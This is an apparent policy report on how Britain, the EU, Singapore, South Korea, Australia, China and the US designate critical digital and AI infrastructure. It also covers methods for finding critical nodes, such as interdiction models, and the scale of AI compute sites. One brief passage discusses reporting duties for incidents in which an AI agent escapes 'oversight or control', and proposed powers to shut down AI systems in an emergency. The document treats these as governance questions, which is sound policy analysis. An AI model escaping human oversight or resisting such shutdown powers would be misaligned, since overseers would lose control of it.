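In a committee debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan accepted part of this criticism, saying size was "not a complete or perfect proxy" for risk. The bill therefore also lets regulators designate critical suppliers of any size. According to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026), the organisation must supply a regulated operator or provider, and an incident that disrupts its supply must be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or the day-to-day functioning of society. This test designates entities based on dependence, so it could reach upstream suppliers.

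The bill leaves the duties of critical suppliers to later regulations. One objection, in written evidence published by the UK Parliament, is that designation without baseline duties leaves supply-chain concentration unaddressed by default. This seems right for now, because Britain has already designated data centres and then waited more than two years for binding requirements.

Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that an AI developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. That is plausible, but losing the model would also have to disrupt the economy or daily life. It is less clear whether the bill covers developers in their own right. Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment, listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), to add "an AI product or service" to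 the definition of a digital service. She wanted to find out whether the existing wording included chatbots.

The government then tabled its own AI amendment on 19 October to learn how AI security incidents occur and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and require tests, wherever the companies are. She also cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. If a new rule caused them to withhold more, British hospitals and banks would have fewer substitutes when a provider failed.

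Miller makes the opposite complaint in *Cyber security*. He points out that the clause lets the government gather information when an incident follows a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but leaves near-miss reporting voluntary. Miller's company monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in wider reporting. His point still holds for rare disasters, where near misses may be the only advance evidence.

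Some members of Parliament also wanted emergency powers. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* gives the text of a Labour MP's clause that would let ministers shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, in an AI emergency. Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar "kill switch" in the Lords, and the government resisted it, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". A shutdown power treats a data centre as dangerous, while designation treats it as essential, and both can apply to the same site. If hospitals depend on the site, ministers will hesitate to switch it off even when they should, unless the hospitals have a tested substitute.

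### Limits on concentration in Britain

Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026) records a proposed amendment that would have limited concentration by stopping a managed service provider (a company that runs other organisations' IT) from serving more than a set number of customers in a sector. The amendment called this number the "critical risk threshold". A cap would limit how many customers one provider's failure could affect. But customers above the limit might have to move to a provider with weaker security, and two providers below it might both depend on the same cloud.

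Other proposals concerned which suppliers Britain relies on. In June 2026 the Commons rejected by 255 votes to 77 a clause requiring a strategy on foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The government later proposed powers to restrict risky technology suppliers (Townsend, 2026, *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure*). Excluding a supplier that a hostile state can influence may well be worthwhile, but it leaves customers with fewer suppliers and so could increase concentration among the rest.

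Britain also has a newer label that developers have good reason to seek, the Data Centre Covenant. Under the Covenant, announced in October 2026, the government will help "strategic" data centres get grid connections if they meet five tests. BCLP's *The UK Government's Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026) lists possible help, including reserving future grid capacity for strategic projects and giving them capacity freed by departing projects. The Covenant is mainly a policy for building capacity, but its security test requires more than a permit does. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) says the test includes cyber standards above the legal baseline and sharing information with the National Cyber Security Centre.

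Builders will try to qualify for the covenant, which is the reverse of threshold avoidance. This could raise security standards at sites whose operators the government would otherwise struggle to persuade, but it could also push capacity towards a few favoured projects. Legal 500 tells investors that eligibility could materially change the relative value of data centres, though the government hasn't yet defined "strategic".

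### Two European directives

NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive from 2022, covers most medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including cloud and data centre services. It takes effect through national laws. Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026) describes the Dutch law, which applies to an estimated 8,100 organisations as well as government bodies. Most are covered automatically because of their sector and size, and must work out for themselves whether they are covered. Ministries can also identify an organisation individually, for example if it is the country's only provider of a service essential to critical social or economic activities, or if its disruption could significantly affect public safety, security or health.

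The sole-provider ground is a crude test of whether another company could replace a provider. If two companies each serve half the country, neither is the sole provider, but if one fails, the other may be unable to take on its customers. To designate either company, a ministry would have to show a significant effect on the public instead.

Organisations covered by NIS2 must register, manage their cyber risks and report significant incidents. For digital services, EU rules define a significant incident. It can be an interruption of 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the service, or a suspected malicious act that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or authenticity of data. Because the rules cover such acts, NIS2 fits the theft or alteration of model weights better than the American statute does.

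NIS2 may not cover the holder of a model's weights. The directive's preamble excludes in-house data centres that a company owns and runs for its own purposes, so a developer that trained models in its own building would not count as a data centre provider, however large the building. Britain's bill would cover the same site from 10 megawatts. A developer that sells access to its models might count as a cloud provider under NIS2, since the directive treats software delivered over a network as cloud computing. A company that only trained models and licensed out the weights would have a stronger case for staying outside the directive.

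National governments have been slow to put NIS2 into effect. They had until October 2024, but the Dutch law entered into force in August 2026 and Austria's on 1 October. The Austrian chamber of commerce, WKÖ (2026), estimates that the Austrian law covers about 4,000 companies, of which about 1,300 had registered by early December. The registration deadline is 4 January 2027, so the others aren't late yet, but the gap suggests that many companies may not know the law applies to them. The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026) reported in August that Ireland still had no law putting NIS2 into effect. Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* describes the bill intended to do so.

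A cloud company can therefore face active supervision in one country while another still has no law. NIS2 reduces this problem within the EU by placing cloud and data centre providers mainly under the country of their main establishment. This simplifies compliance but gives companies some reason to choose their base according to how strict the regulator is. Nothing suggests that AI companies have done so because of NIS2, and tax and energy prices probably matter more to them.

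The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, also from 2022, is closer to designation in the strict sense. It required national governments to identify critical entities in 11 sectors, including digital infrastructure, by July 2026. Their criteria, which are much better than a megawatt threshold, are how many people use a service, which other sectors depend on it, how severe and long a disruption would be, and whether alternatives exist.

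For digital infrastructure, though, the answers have limited effect. The directive exempts critical entities in that sector from its main duties, such as risk assessments and resilience plans that cover sabotage and natural hazards, because NIS2 already regulates them. Governments may add national rules, but without them, a data centre company identified as critical mainly becomes an "essential" entity under NIS2, whatever its size, and is supervised more closely. NIS2 does require protection against physical threats to computer systems, which narrows the gap left by the exemption.

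### Why the AI Act's "systemic risk" means something else

The EU's AI Act has a category for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act ties this risk to a model's capabilities, whereas in finance the term refers to a failure that spreads. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including how many businesses use it.

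The category covers models because the dangers it addresses come from the models themselves, wherever they run. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is about as dangerous in one data centre as in another, and regulating a particular building would do little once the developer moved the weights. Critical infrastructure rules instead address dependence on a particular site or company.

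The Act requires developers of these models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber threats. A training cluster could therefore come under a security duty even if NIS2 exempted it as an in-house data centre. However, the duty ends if the model falls outside the category, and it doesn't require the developer to keep a service running or help customers find another.

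Designating services by their number of users doesn't necessarily solve this either. In September 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026). That law applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Those rules concern matters such as illegal content and harm to public debate, so OpenAI could meet all of them and still leave its users without a fallback during an outage.

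### How financial regulators choose critical suppliers

Financial rules go furthest in regulating technology companies based on who depends on them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, allows the EU's three financial supervisory authorities to designate a technology supplier as a critical third party. They consider how a large failure would affect financial services, how important the firms that use the supplier are, how far those firms rely on it for critical functions, including through subcontractors, and how hard it would be to replace. Detailed criteria from 2024 add numerical cut-offs, based largely on whether at least a tenth of financial firms of a given type depend on the supplier.

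The authorities get their data from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. For suppliers that support critical functions, a firm also rates how easily it could replace the supplier and records whether it has identified an alternative. This is the most systematic attempt to measure substitutability in any of these regimes, but each rating covers only one firm switching on its own, so the combined ratings can understate how hard it would be to replace a supplier that many firms use. If a hundred banks use the same AI model, each might correctly report that it could switch to a rival within a month. But if the provider failed, all hundred would ask the rival for capacity at once, and it might not have enough chips to serve them.

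In November 2025 the authorities published their first list, which named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and the data centre companies Equinix and Digital Realty. No company on the list mainly develops AI models, although the three cloud companies sell access to them. DORA's definition of technology services does not exclude specialist AI developers. Such a developer may also reach many banks through the large clouds, in which case supervisors could examine the developer as a subcontractor without designating it.

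One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each designated supplier and can demand information, inspect premises and issue recommendations. If a supplier refuses to cooperate with an investigation, the overseer can impose daily penalties of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The supplier can decline to follow a recommendation if it explains why, but national regulators can then, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. This threat is weakest against the suppliers that customers would struggle most to leave, and that difficulty is one of the grounds for designation.

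Britain's regime took effect at the same time, but there a ministry, the Treasury, decides which third parties are critical. It can designate one if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. By law, the Treasury must consider how material the services are and how many firms, of what kinds, use them. The regulators advise the Treasury and also consider how easily the services could be replaced. Any kind of service can qualify, so an AI developer could be eligible.

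A designated supplier in Britain must map the resources behind its important services, manage risks from its own suppliers, test its response to severe disruption and report incidents. It must also plan for an orderly end to its services, including the return of customers' data. This duty affects substitutability because customers can't switch to another supplier in time if they can't get their data out.

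The Treasury made no designations in the regime's first year. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee noted this and pressed the Treasury to designate the most important AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year. The EU had already completed its first list when the committee reported, for a market with many of the same suppliers, which makes the British delay harder to justify. Some caution was still reasonable, because designating the wrong companies would waste supervisors' limited time.

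Neither regime limits how many firms may rely on one supplier. DORA requires a financial firm to consider concentration before it signs a contract for a critical function. This has a limited effect because each bank may sensibly choose the most reliable cloud provider, even if they all end up choosing the same one.

Designation could make this worse if customers took it as a seal of approval. British rules let a supplier say that it has been designated but forbid it to imply that regulators have approved or endorsed it. DORA keeps financial firms fully responsible for the risks of using their suppliers, so a bank can't rely on the EU's list in place of its own checks. These measures address misleading advertising and lazy purchasing, but they can't remove designated suppliers' advantage altogether, because a careful bank might reasonably prefer a supplier that regulators inspect.

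### Singapore, South Korea, Australia and China

Singapore has chosen to license data centres under a Digital Infrastructure Bill, which its parliament passed in October 2026. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence for "foundational digital infrastructure". The regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10 percent of their turnover in Singapore. The law also covers the economic benefits that Singapore expects in return for scarce land and power, and operators may face action if they break their promises to deliver them. Singapore has a separate regime for critical information infrastructure, whose code of practice it updated in September, according to Stephenson Harwood.

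South Korea changed its laws after a 2022 outage at Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app. Its disaster rules now cover online services with at least 10 million daily users or 2 percent of national internet traffic, along with very large data centres. The government can require these operators to duplicate their servers, storage and power supplies and spread them out. The rules are unusual in addressing the concentration of one company's systems in one place, but they don't address the risk of many customers choosing the same company. They were also written for private operators, not for government facilities like the data centre where a fire in September 2025 took hundreds of public services offline.

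Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act comes closest to designating assets according to who depends on them. A data centre or cloud asset is critical if its operator knows that it mainly serves a government body, or stores or processes important business data for another critical asset. Customers have to tell the operator when they rely on it in this way. A small AI host could therefore become critical when it signs a contract with an electricity company, which is also when an outage at the host would begin to matter. But the rule does not cover a training cluster with no such customers, and it depends on customers knowing which companies their own suppliers rely on.

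Operators must register, run a risk management programme and report the most serious incidents within 12 hours. The minister can also declare an asset a "system of national significance", which can bring further duties such as cyber exercises. The law keeps these declarations confidential, so attackers don't get a list of targets and companies can't use the declaration in their advertising. But customers also can't tell how many of their suppliers depend on the same declared system.

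Under China's 2021 regulation on critical information infrastructure, the agencies in charge of each sector write their own criteria, identify operators and notify them. The agencies must consider how important a system is to the sector's core business, how much harm would follow if it were destroyed, failed or leaked data, and its effect on other industries. Because data leaks count, an agency could designate a store of model weights even if no service depended on it. Operators must set up a security team, run background checks on key staff, assess their risks every year and give priority to "secure and trustworthy" products. Purchases that might affect national security must pass a government review. Most of the criteria are not public, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether any AI developer is covered.

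### The regimes compared

In the table, a rule counts as addressing concentration only if it affects how many customers or systems depend on one provider or place, so closer supervision of a large provider doesn't count.

| Regime | Trigger | Level | Main duties | Addresses concentration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, data centres (bill) | 1 megawatt, or 10 for enterprise sites | Entity, through its sites | Security measures, incident reports, notices to customers | No |
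| Britain, critical suppliers (bill) | Regulator finds that disruption would significantly affect the economy or society | Entity | Left to later regulations | Could identify it; no limit yet |
| EU, NIS2 | Sector and size, or individual identification | Entity | Registration, risk management, incident reports | Little, beyond supply-chain checks |
| EU, Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Government finds that disruption would be significant | Entity | Mostly left to NIS2 for digital infrastructure | Considers alternatives when identifying entities |
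| EU, DORA | Financial firms' reliance and difficulty of replacement | Entity | Inspections, information, response to recommendations | Partly; firms must assess it but face no cap |
| Britain, critical third parties | Treasury finds a threat to financial stability or confidence | Entity | Mapping, testing, incident reports, exit plans | Partly, by making exit easier |
| Singapore | Major data centres | Entity, through its sites | Licence, security and resilience standards | No clear limit on reliance |
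| South Korea | Users, traffic or data centre size | Entity | Disaster plans, duplicated and dispersed systems | Yes, within one company |
| Australia | Government or critical-infrastructure customers | Asset | Registration, risk programme, incident reports | Reveals dependence but doesn't limit it |
| China | Sector agency's criteria | Asset, with duties on its operator | Security team, staff checks, annual assessments, purchasing reviews | Considers effects on other industries; no cap |

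## Methods for finding critical nodes

Most designation rules use triggers that a regulator can easily measure, such as megawatts, users or turnover. To know whether these triggers identify the critical nodes, a regulator has to work out what would happen if each node failed. Analysts do this in four main ways. They set thresholds for the harm a loss would cause, trace what an important function depends on, rank firms by size and connections, or search mathematically for the most damaging combination of losses.

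A small invented example helps compare the methods. Three data centres, A, B and C, run the same service and handle 50, 30 and 20 units of demand. A is full, B has room for 20 more units and C has room for 10. Users of A and B sign in through one shared login service, while C has its own. When something fails, the operators move as much demand as they can to whatever still works.

| Node lost | Demand interrupted | Spare capacity left elsewhere | Demand unserved |
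|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Login service | 80 | 10 | 70 |

A ranking by size puts A first and omits the login service, which handles no demand of its own. But losing the login service does three and a half times as much damage as losing A. The ranking also puts B below A, although losing either one leaves 20 units unserved. B is smaller, but losing it also removes its spare capacity.

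These figures measure consequence, not risk. If A failed once a year and the login service once a decade, and their outages lasted equally long, A would cause more expected harm, but the login service would still cause the worst single loss.

### Consequence thresholds

The simplest method is to list an asset if losing it would cause more than a set level of harm. The main American example is the National Critical Infrastructure Prioritization Program, which CISA runs. According to the Congressional Research Service, the program's criteria have covered four consequences since 2009: deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation and damage to national security. An assessor chooses an asset, imagines an event that disables it, estimates each consequence and compares the estimates with the thresholds.

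This lets officials compare very different sites, such as a dam and a data centre, and a small site can qualify if enough depends on it. But some of the measures, such as evacuation, suit dams and chemical plants better, because a data centre outage doesn't require evacuating a city.

The estimates are the hard part. State governments nominate most of the assets, and several told federal auditors that they lacked the expertise to build scenarios and model complex systems. To assess data centre A, a state official would need to know who its customers are, what they would lose and whether B and C could take over. If the threshold were 25 units, A and B would both go on the list if the official counted interrupted demand, but neither would if the official counted unserved demand. The login service is over the threshold on either measure, but an official who works from a register of buildings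 probably won't think to nominate it.

Results also depend on where one asset ends and the next begins. In early federal data collection, San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations separately. Similarly, a data-centre campus could exceed a threshold if counted as one asset but fall below it if its ten buildings were each counted separately.

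The method can also miss combinations because it considers one loss at a time. Losing A and C together would leave 50 units unserved, although neither loss alone reaches the threshold of 25.

Officials can apply the same idea to companies. *Examining Critical Infrastructure Definitions and Priorities* (Kolasky, 2025) describes the "Section 9" list, which a 2013 executive order created for infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects. From 2018 to 2022, Kolasky led the CISA centre that maintains the list. It names corporations in the low hundreds, mostly in energy, telecommunications and finance. Officials can use it to see whom to call, but it doesn't clearly identify which of a company's systems need protection.

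### Function mapping

Function mapping starts from a service that people need, often one of CISA's 55 national critical functions, and works backwards. These functions fall into four groups (connect, distribute, manage and supply) and range from satellite positioning and timing to preserving constitutional rights.

An analyst might begin with medical care. Hospitals need patient records, the records system runs in a data centre, and the data centre needs electricity, cooling, network links and a way to check who is signing in. The analyst asks the same questions about each supplier and marks where separate branches meet. In the example, the branches from A and B meet at the login service. CISA's list includes identity management as a function, which gives the analyst a reason to ask about it.

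A chain of suppliers has no natural end, because every supplier has suppliers. An analyst can reasonably stop where the function could continue without the next supplier until someone replaced it. Finding that point requires knowing, for example, how long a hospital can manage on paper records, which a diagram of connections doesn't show.

Prier, Strong and Welburn (2023), in *Interdependence Across the National Critical Functions*, tried to quantify the connections between functions. They matched functions to industries and used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, to estimate how much value each function's output supports further down the chain. Pipelines ranked first, with every dollar of output generating about $1.80 across the system of functions. Education and training ranked fourth, far above electricity distribution.

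That order would be a poor guide in an emergency, since a country can close its schools for a week much more easily than it can go without power. Prier and colleagues caution that the ranking shows the strength of economic ties, not importance to society. The total effect also depends on how large a function is. Their calculation did not let one function replace another, such as roads taking over from railways, and it used pre-pandemic data. Some functions, such as maintaining supply chains, matched no industry.

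Payment records also don't show dependence that comes from sharing a location. Prier and colleagues cite internet cables that run through a sewer tunnel, where damage to the tunnel could also cut the cables. An accountant might find no purchase linking the sewer to a bank that uses those cables. To find such a link, someone has to look at maps or visit the site.

A broad list of functions can't set priorities by itself, because every function on it is critical by definition. Kolasky would start with five "lifeline" functions: communications, energy, transport, water, and cloud computing and data management. For each one, officials would record which companies and sites carry the most volume, how widely others use them, and which technologies and materials they rely on. This is more manageable than tracing all 55 functions, but it leaves out healthcare, food and finance at first, and Kolasky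 accepts that the list may need to change. Ranking by volume could also miss the login service in the example, as ranking by size does, unless officials trace the supporting technologies that far.

### RAND's ranking of firms

RAND's *Identifying and Prioritizing Systemically Important Entities* (2023) sets out a method developed for CISA's risk centre. The method first identifies organisations by their potential to affect national critical functions, then ranks them by measures of size and interconnectedness. It covers both the firms that write software and the firms and federal agencies that install it.

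The method builds on *Identifying Critical IT Products and Services* by Romanosky, Bordeaux and colleagues (2022), who developed a way to link the functions to particular software companies. They also mapped who owns the most-referenced software libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse) and what those libraries depend on. They found that smaller firms with more connections can create disproportionately large risks. This is the main reason to measure interconnectedness as well as size, and doing so could add the login service to a list that would exclude it based on size alone.

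Interconnectedness can mean several things. One measure, which Geneson, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating systemic importance with missing data in input-output graphs*, analyse, gives each of N firms an influence score:

v = (α/N) (I − (1 − α)W)<sup>−1</sup> **1**

W is a table of how much firms buy from one another, I is the identity matrix (the matrix equivalent of the number one), **1** is a column of ones, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Every firm starts with the same base score, α/N. It then gains part of each customer's score, in proportion to how much that customer buys from it. The inverse adds up direct links, links through one intermediary, links through two and so on, with each further step counting for less. A supplier can therefore score highly because its customers have important customers.

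The weakness is that purchases are a poor measure of need. If A and B each spend 1 percent of their purchasing budget on the login service, its score will be barely above the minimum, even though neither can work without it.

The data have a similar gap. RAND's *Too Interconnected to Fail* (2020) describes an earlier network of American firms, built from the annual reports of public companies. These reports name customers that account for more than 10 percent of a company's revenue, and the researchers used statistics to estimate the links missing from the reports. Amazon, Apple, Comcast and AT&T ranked near the top. A private login company would not file such a report, and a public one with thousands of small customers might have none large enough to name.

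Yet that kind of supplier can matter a great deal. RAND gives the example of Dyn, which helped browsers find websites. A cyberattack on it in 2016 took Netflix, PayPal and the BBC offline for several hours. Statistical estimates can fill in typical links between firms, but they are less likely to reveal an unusual link that nobody has recorded.

Better data would make critical nodes easier to find. *Building an alliance to map global supply networks* (Pichler, 2023) notes that researchers often know a single firm's direct suppliers and customers but can't connect them to the rest of the economy. Lending is easier to trace. IIASA (2018) reports on a study that reconstructed the financial links between 796 Austrian banks and 49,363 firms from data on about 80 percent of the firms' debts to banks. The researchers could score each firm by the share of economic value that its distress would affect.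 Software has no equivalent records. The closest are the registers of technology contracts that EU financial firms keep under DORA, but these cover only one industry.

One partial remedy is to rank the customers first, then look at their suppliers. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, takes this approach to cyber risk in finance. It identifies the most important financial institutions, then examines the technology network for concentrations that could harm the financial system. In the example, an analyst using this method would start with A and B and soon find the login service.

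Even with perfect data, size and interconnectedness do not show whether anyone else could do the same work. For example, the Open Markets Institute's *Systemic Supply Chain Risk* describes how flooding after Hurricane Katrina stopped the only US plant making Folgers coffee for three weeks. The country had no shortage because other manufacturers filled the gap. International rules for the largest banks score substitutability separately from size, interconnectedness, complexity and cross-border activity, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Sizing Up Systemic Risk* (2017).

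### Interdiction models

Interdiction models deal with substitution directly. They search for the set of losses that does the most damage after operators have rerouted as well as they can. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, write the problem as:

max<sub>x</sub> min<sub>y</sub> c·y

Here x represents which nodes are lost, y represents how operators run what remains, and c·y is the resulting cost, including the cost of unmet demand. The model finds the cheapest way to operate for each possible x, then selects the x with the highest minimum cost. The analyst has to supply a working model of the system, the capacity of each part, the cost of unmet demand and a limit on how many parts can fail at once.

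In the example, the most damaging single loss is the login service. The most damaging pair is the login service and C, and losing both leaves all 100 units unserved. A planner could not predict this pair from a table of single losses, where C comes last because losing it alone does no harm. C becomes important only when A and B are down and it is all that remains. A planner who protected the top of that table might choose the login service and A, leaving C exposed.

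Brown and colleagues see a serious flaw in any ranked list. A ranking forms its best group of three by adding one item to its best group of two, but the actual best groups of two and three may have no items in common. They compare the problem to placing bomb-disposal trucks. A town with one truck would put it in the centre, while a town with two would probably put them in two other places.

Their test on a hypothetical electricity grid shows how much this can cost. The grid had 69 power lines, of which attackers could cut four and defenders could protect eight. Without protection, the worst attack cost about $915,000 an hour in unserved demand. The best defence reduced this to about $421,000, and it protected only two of the four lines cut in that attack. A planner who protected all four first, then chose the best four others, would still face a cost of about $538,000, almost 28 percent more.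 This is one small test system, so the percentage doesn't carry over to data centres, but planners anywhere could easily make the same mistake.

The search sometimes produces a simple plan. In a model of the Louisiana part of the US emergency oil reserve, destroying the two storage sites reduced output to zero. Once the researchers protected a central "backbone" of sites and pipelines, an attacker had to destroy at least seven other components to halve output.

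The method assumes an attacker who knows the whole system and wants to do as much damage as possible. Brown and colleagues defend this as prudent, because a less capable attacker will do less harm. How real attackers choose targets is a separate question. The method is less cautious about operators, because it assumes they reroute perfectly. Real engineers may take hours to move demand from A to B, and more than 20 units would go unserved in the meantime.

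Large systems also make the calculations harder. In 2006 the researchers could find the worst attack on a full-scale grid but could not yet find the best defence. Computers are much more powerful now, so missing information is probably the bigger obstacle. If the analyst leaves the login service out of the model, the search will return A or B as the worst single loss, and the precision of the result will make the error harder to notice.

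This form of the model represents a loss as missing capacity or added cost, so it doesn't cover the theft of model weights. An analyst would need to estimate the harm from theft separately, perhaps with its own consequence threshold.

### Why a list goes stale

If a new customer takes up B's 20 spare units, losing A will leave 40 units unserved instead of 20, and losing C will leave 20 instead of none. Losing C would then do as much damage as losing A did before. C's building, customers and equipment have not changed, so an inspector who visited only C would find no reason to change its status.

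Time of day can matter as much. If demand halves overnight at all three sites, operators can cover the loss of any one site, and losing the login service leaves 20 units unserved rather than 70. A list of critical nodes based on average demand would understate the daytime danger.

Which site is most critical also depends on the function being studied. If C runs the only copy of a model that ambulance dispatchers use, C is the most critical site for emergency services even though it is the smallest. Spare capacity at any of the sites doesn't change this, because A and B don't have the model. An analyst using the same map to study online shopping would reach a different answer.

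Which nodes are critical also depends on the type of emergency. Kolasky recalls that officials tried to use the federal threshold list to set priorities after hurricanes and during the COVID-19 pandemic. He says it was a helpful start but always fell short, which he blames on how officials collected and maintained the data. Part of the difficulty may be more basic, since a region needs different sites after a flood than when workers are ill. Sommerer, Schauer and colleagues (2025), in *How Critical is Critical?*, are working towards a way of choosing critical entities for each kind of disaster.

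The federal threshold list is supposed to be updated once a year, but a cloud company can fill its spare capacity or move a service to another region much faster than that. More frequent updates would help, but each one takes up operators' and officials' time. It may be better to keep the underlying data current and work out what is critical when the need arises. A federal database, Homeland Infrastructure Foundation-Level Data, works roughly this way. It covers hundreds of types of asset, including some, such as truck-driving schools and cruise terminals, that would rarely qualify as critical but might matter in a particular emergency. Designation can't be this flexible, because a company needs to know in advance whether it has duties. A regulator could instead keep the legal status stable and recalculate priorities for help and inspections more often.

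### Secret and public lists

Australia and the United States both keep some lists of critical nodes secret to avoid guiding attackers. Secrecy helps less when attackers can find the same information elsewhere. Brown and colleagues had teams of military officers study real infrastructure using public sources, which often provided everything needed to plan a devastating attack. But the officers had expert help with the modelling, and a published list would save a less skilled attacker that work. A cloud company's internal dependencies are also much harder to see from outside than a pipeline.

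Hiding defences can be very effective. In the same researchers' model of a stretch of the US border, the best visible arrangement of patrols and sensors detected 11 percent of infiltrators, while a hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks detected 60 percent. The researchers expected infiltrators to discover these measures eventually, but a defender can move roadblocks. Hiding a data centre's importance offers less lasting protection because the data centre stays in one place.

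Secrecy mainly harms people who would use the list well. Kolasky says that tight restrictions on the federal list limited its use during emergencies. Customers are harmed more, since a hospital that kept B as a backup for A would discover that they shared a login service only when both failed. Outsiders also cannot point out important omissions from a secret list. In 2025, Homeland Security also closed the public version of its infrastructure database, and the Congressional Research Service notes concerns that people outside the federal government would find it harder to get data they need in emergencies.

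Publicity also has a diplomatic use, because a government can't ask an adversary to spare targets without naming them. In 2021 President Biden gave President Putin a list of the 16 US critical infrastructure sectors and told him, in effect, not to attack them. The list was probably too broad to set a credible limit, since it covered whole sectors.

Publishing the names of very large companies adds little risk. Attackers didn't need the EU's list of critical third parties to learn that many banks use Amazon Web Services. Deciding whether to name an obscure supplier is much harder, because both attackers and customers would learn something new. A regulator could tell only the affected customers, in confidence, but if there were thousands of them, the information would probably leak. It would be safer to remove the dependence before revealing it. If B had its own login service, the worst single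 loss in the example would fall from 70 units to 20, and an attacker would gain much less from knowing which login service A uses.

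## Which parts of AI infrastructure meet the tests

To apply these methods to AI, an analyst needs to know how large the main sites are, what runs on them and what could take over if one stopped. Outsiders can now estimate size fairly well, but they know less about what runs on each site and very little about how quickly its users could switch to another.

### The largest sites

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, measures data centres in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this unit compares a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. The capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. By late May 2026, the largest was Meta's Prometheus, with about 760,000. Epoch projected that Colossus 2, a Tennessee site owned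 by the developer SpaceXAI, would reach 1.1 million in July.

Chinese sites are much smaller. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest in China, but in November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the researchers measured the cooling equipment on satellite images and inferred the site's power from how much heat that equipment could remove. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside.

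A site's rank in the world is a poor measure of its importance to its own country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15 percent. If Horinger stopped, its users would probably have fewer alternatives than the American users of a site the same size. Some of Horinger's users might also be abroad, since many companies rent computing power remotely.

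Sites are often owned by one company and used by another. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used six of the sites that Epoch listed as running in mid-2026, all of them owned by Amazon, SpaceXAI or a smaller company, Fluidstack. This complicates entity designation, because the owner controls the building and its power supply, while the user controls much of the software and has the most to lose if someone steals the weights. A duty on only one of them would leave part of the site's security to a contract between the two.

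### If a training cluster stops

A training run can last for months, so developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights and the other data needed to resume. If a cluster saves one every hour and then loses power, the developer loses about half an hour of work on average, plus the time to restart. If the data centre is destroyed, checkpoints protect the work only if a copy survives somewhere else, and the machines still have to be replaced. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026) reports that a new data centre usually takes 18 to 24 months to build in the United States and 12 to 18 in China.

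Large developers can move some of the work in the meantime. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025. The largest site it used then, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, had about 370,000, which OpenAI shared with Microsoft. If that site had gone down, OpenAI would have lost at most about a fifth of its computing power. The loss would still have seriously disrupted a training run designed for that site. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* rates training as the hardest AI work to relocate.

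One postponed training run gives some evidence of how much a pause harms people other than the developer. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the main training run for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Its existing services kept running, and it released two new models on 9 November. The test is imperfect because Anthropic chose the date, kept its chips and continued smaller research runs, none of which would be possible after a fire that destroyed a cluster. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, also points out that nobody outside the company can check when training was due to start. But the episode fits the general expectation that a stopped training run harms the developer first, and the public only later, when a model arrives late.

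This makes it hard to call a training cluster critical on grounds of immediate harm. A government could still argue that months of delay would endanger national security if a rival were close behind, but that argument is about strategic advantage and depends on the size of the country's lead as well as on the cluster.

### Training across several sites

Developers can also train one model at several sites. Each site trains on its own share of the data and sends the others its updates to the weights, which all the sites then apply to their copies of the model. Exchanging updates after every step requires very fast links between sites. Exchanging them less often makes slower links workable, but training is usually less efficient.

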